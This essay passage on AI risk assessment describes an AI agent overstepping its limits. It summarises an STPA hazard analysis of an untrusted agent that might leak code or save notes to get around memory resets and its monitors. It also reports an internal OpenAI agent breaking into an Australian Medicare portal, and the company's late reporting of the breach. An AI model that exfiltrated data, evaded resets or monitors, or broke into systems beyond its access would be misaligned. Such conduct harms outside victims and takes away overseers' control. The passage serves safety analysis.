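Defenders of PRA who value the process more than the final number might ask how developers look for hazards. Developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method, according to Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). To show what such a method could offer, Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from earlier research in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools) helps researchers inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and it might send secret code to outsiders. Other models and a human auditor check its work, while a layer of software passes messages between them and resets the agent's memory.

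The analysis identified several ways this arrangement could fail. Staff might delay shutting the agent down after it tries to send out code. An auditor might approve a malicious program. The agent might also save notes in the company's files and read them after its memory has been reset. This last case is a clear design hazard, because it can happen while the file store and the reset both work as specified.

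Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The engineers were judging with hindsight, but that is a good result for so little work.

The demonstration also shows where the process needs a judgment of likelihood. Mylius started with six possible losses and 18 hazards, and concentrated on one of each. He then picked four unsafe control actions to illustrate different causes, without claiming that they mattered most. A company with a limited budget could not choose its priorities that way. STPA records which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, partly to help with priorities, but three of these four could lead to 12 hazards each and the other to 10, so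 the record hardly separates them. To choose between faster shutdowns and more reliable memory resets, the company would have to judge how often each is likely to fail.

Reducing one of the hazards can also increase another. Mylius lists both failing to shut the agent down when it is sending out code and shutting it down when it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 99% of real attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. If the agent makes one real attempt in 100,000 tasks, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and staff who shut everything down at each alarm will soon stop doing so. If it makes one attempt in 1,000 tasks, about one alarm in 11 is real, and an immediate shutdown is much easier to justify. The company can use STPA to identify both dangers, but it cannot write a sensible shutdown rule without some idea of how often the agent will try to send out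 code.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a real incident in Australia from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

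By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

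The email came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented what had happened, and at least 29 passed afterwards. An assessment could easily have missed both delays. For example, the pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's August report all begin with something a model does, so slow reporting by a company is not among them. STPA is more likely to find slow reporting, because analysts must ask what would happen if each control action came too late. But they ask this only about actions in their diagram. Mylius's example includes a delayed shutdown but no warning to outside victims, because all six losses he lists fall on the AI company. He notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses.

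An assessor who had thought of late reporting before June would have had little basis for estimating its probability. Information Age calls the breach the first of its kind in Australia, so there was no record of how quickly companies report such breaches. But as with skipped maintenance checks, the steps that cause the delay are easier to measure than the final event. A company could plant 20 simulated break-ins in its logs and time how long its staff take to report them. If they reported only 15 within a week, the estimated chance of a late report would be 25%, with a plausible range from about 9% to 49%. Services Australia could have sent a test message to its own tip-off address.

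The value of a reporting deadline is clear without that estimate. The EU Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. If Australia had had the same rule and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI's report would have been due no later than 17 August. But the deadline would not have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner. The company would have had to check its runs much earlier, and whether it is worth checking billions of them promptly depends on how many are likely to contain a break-in.
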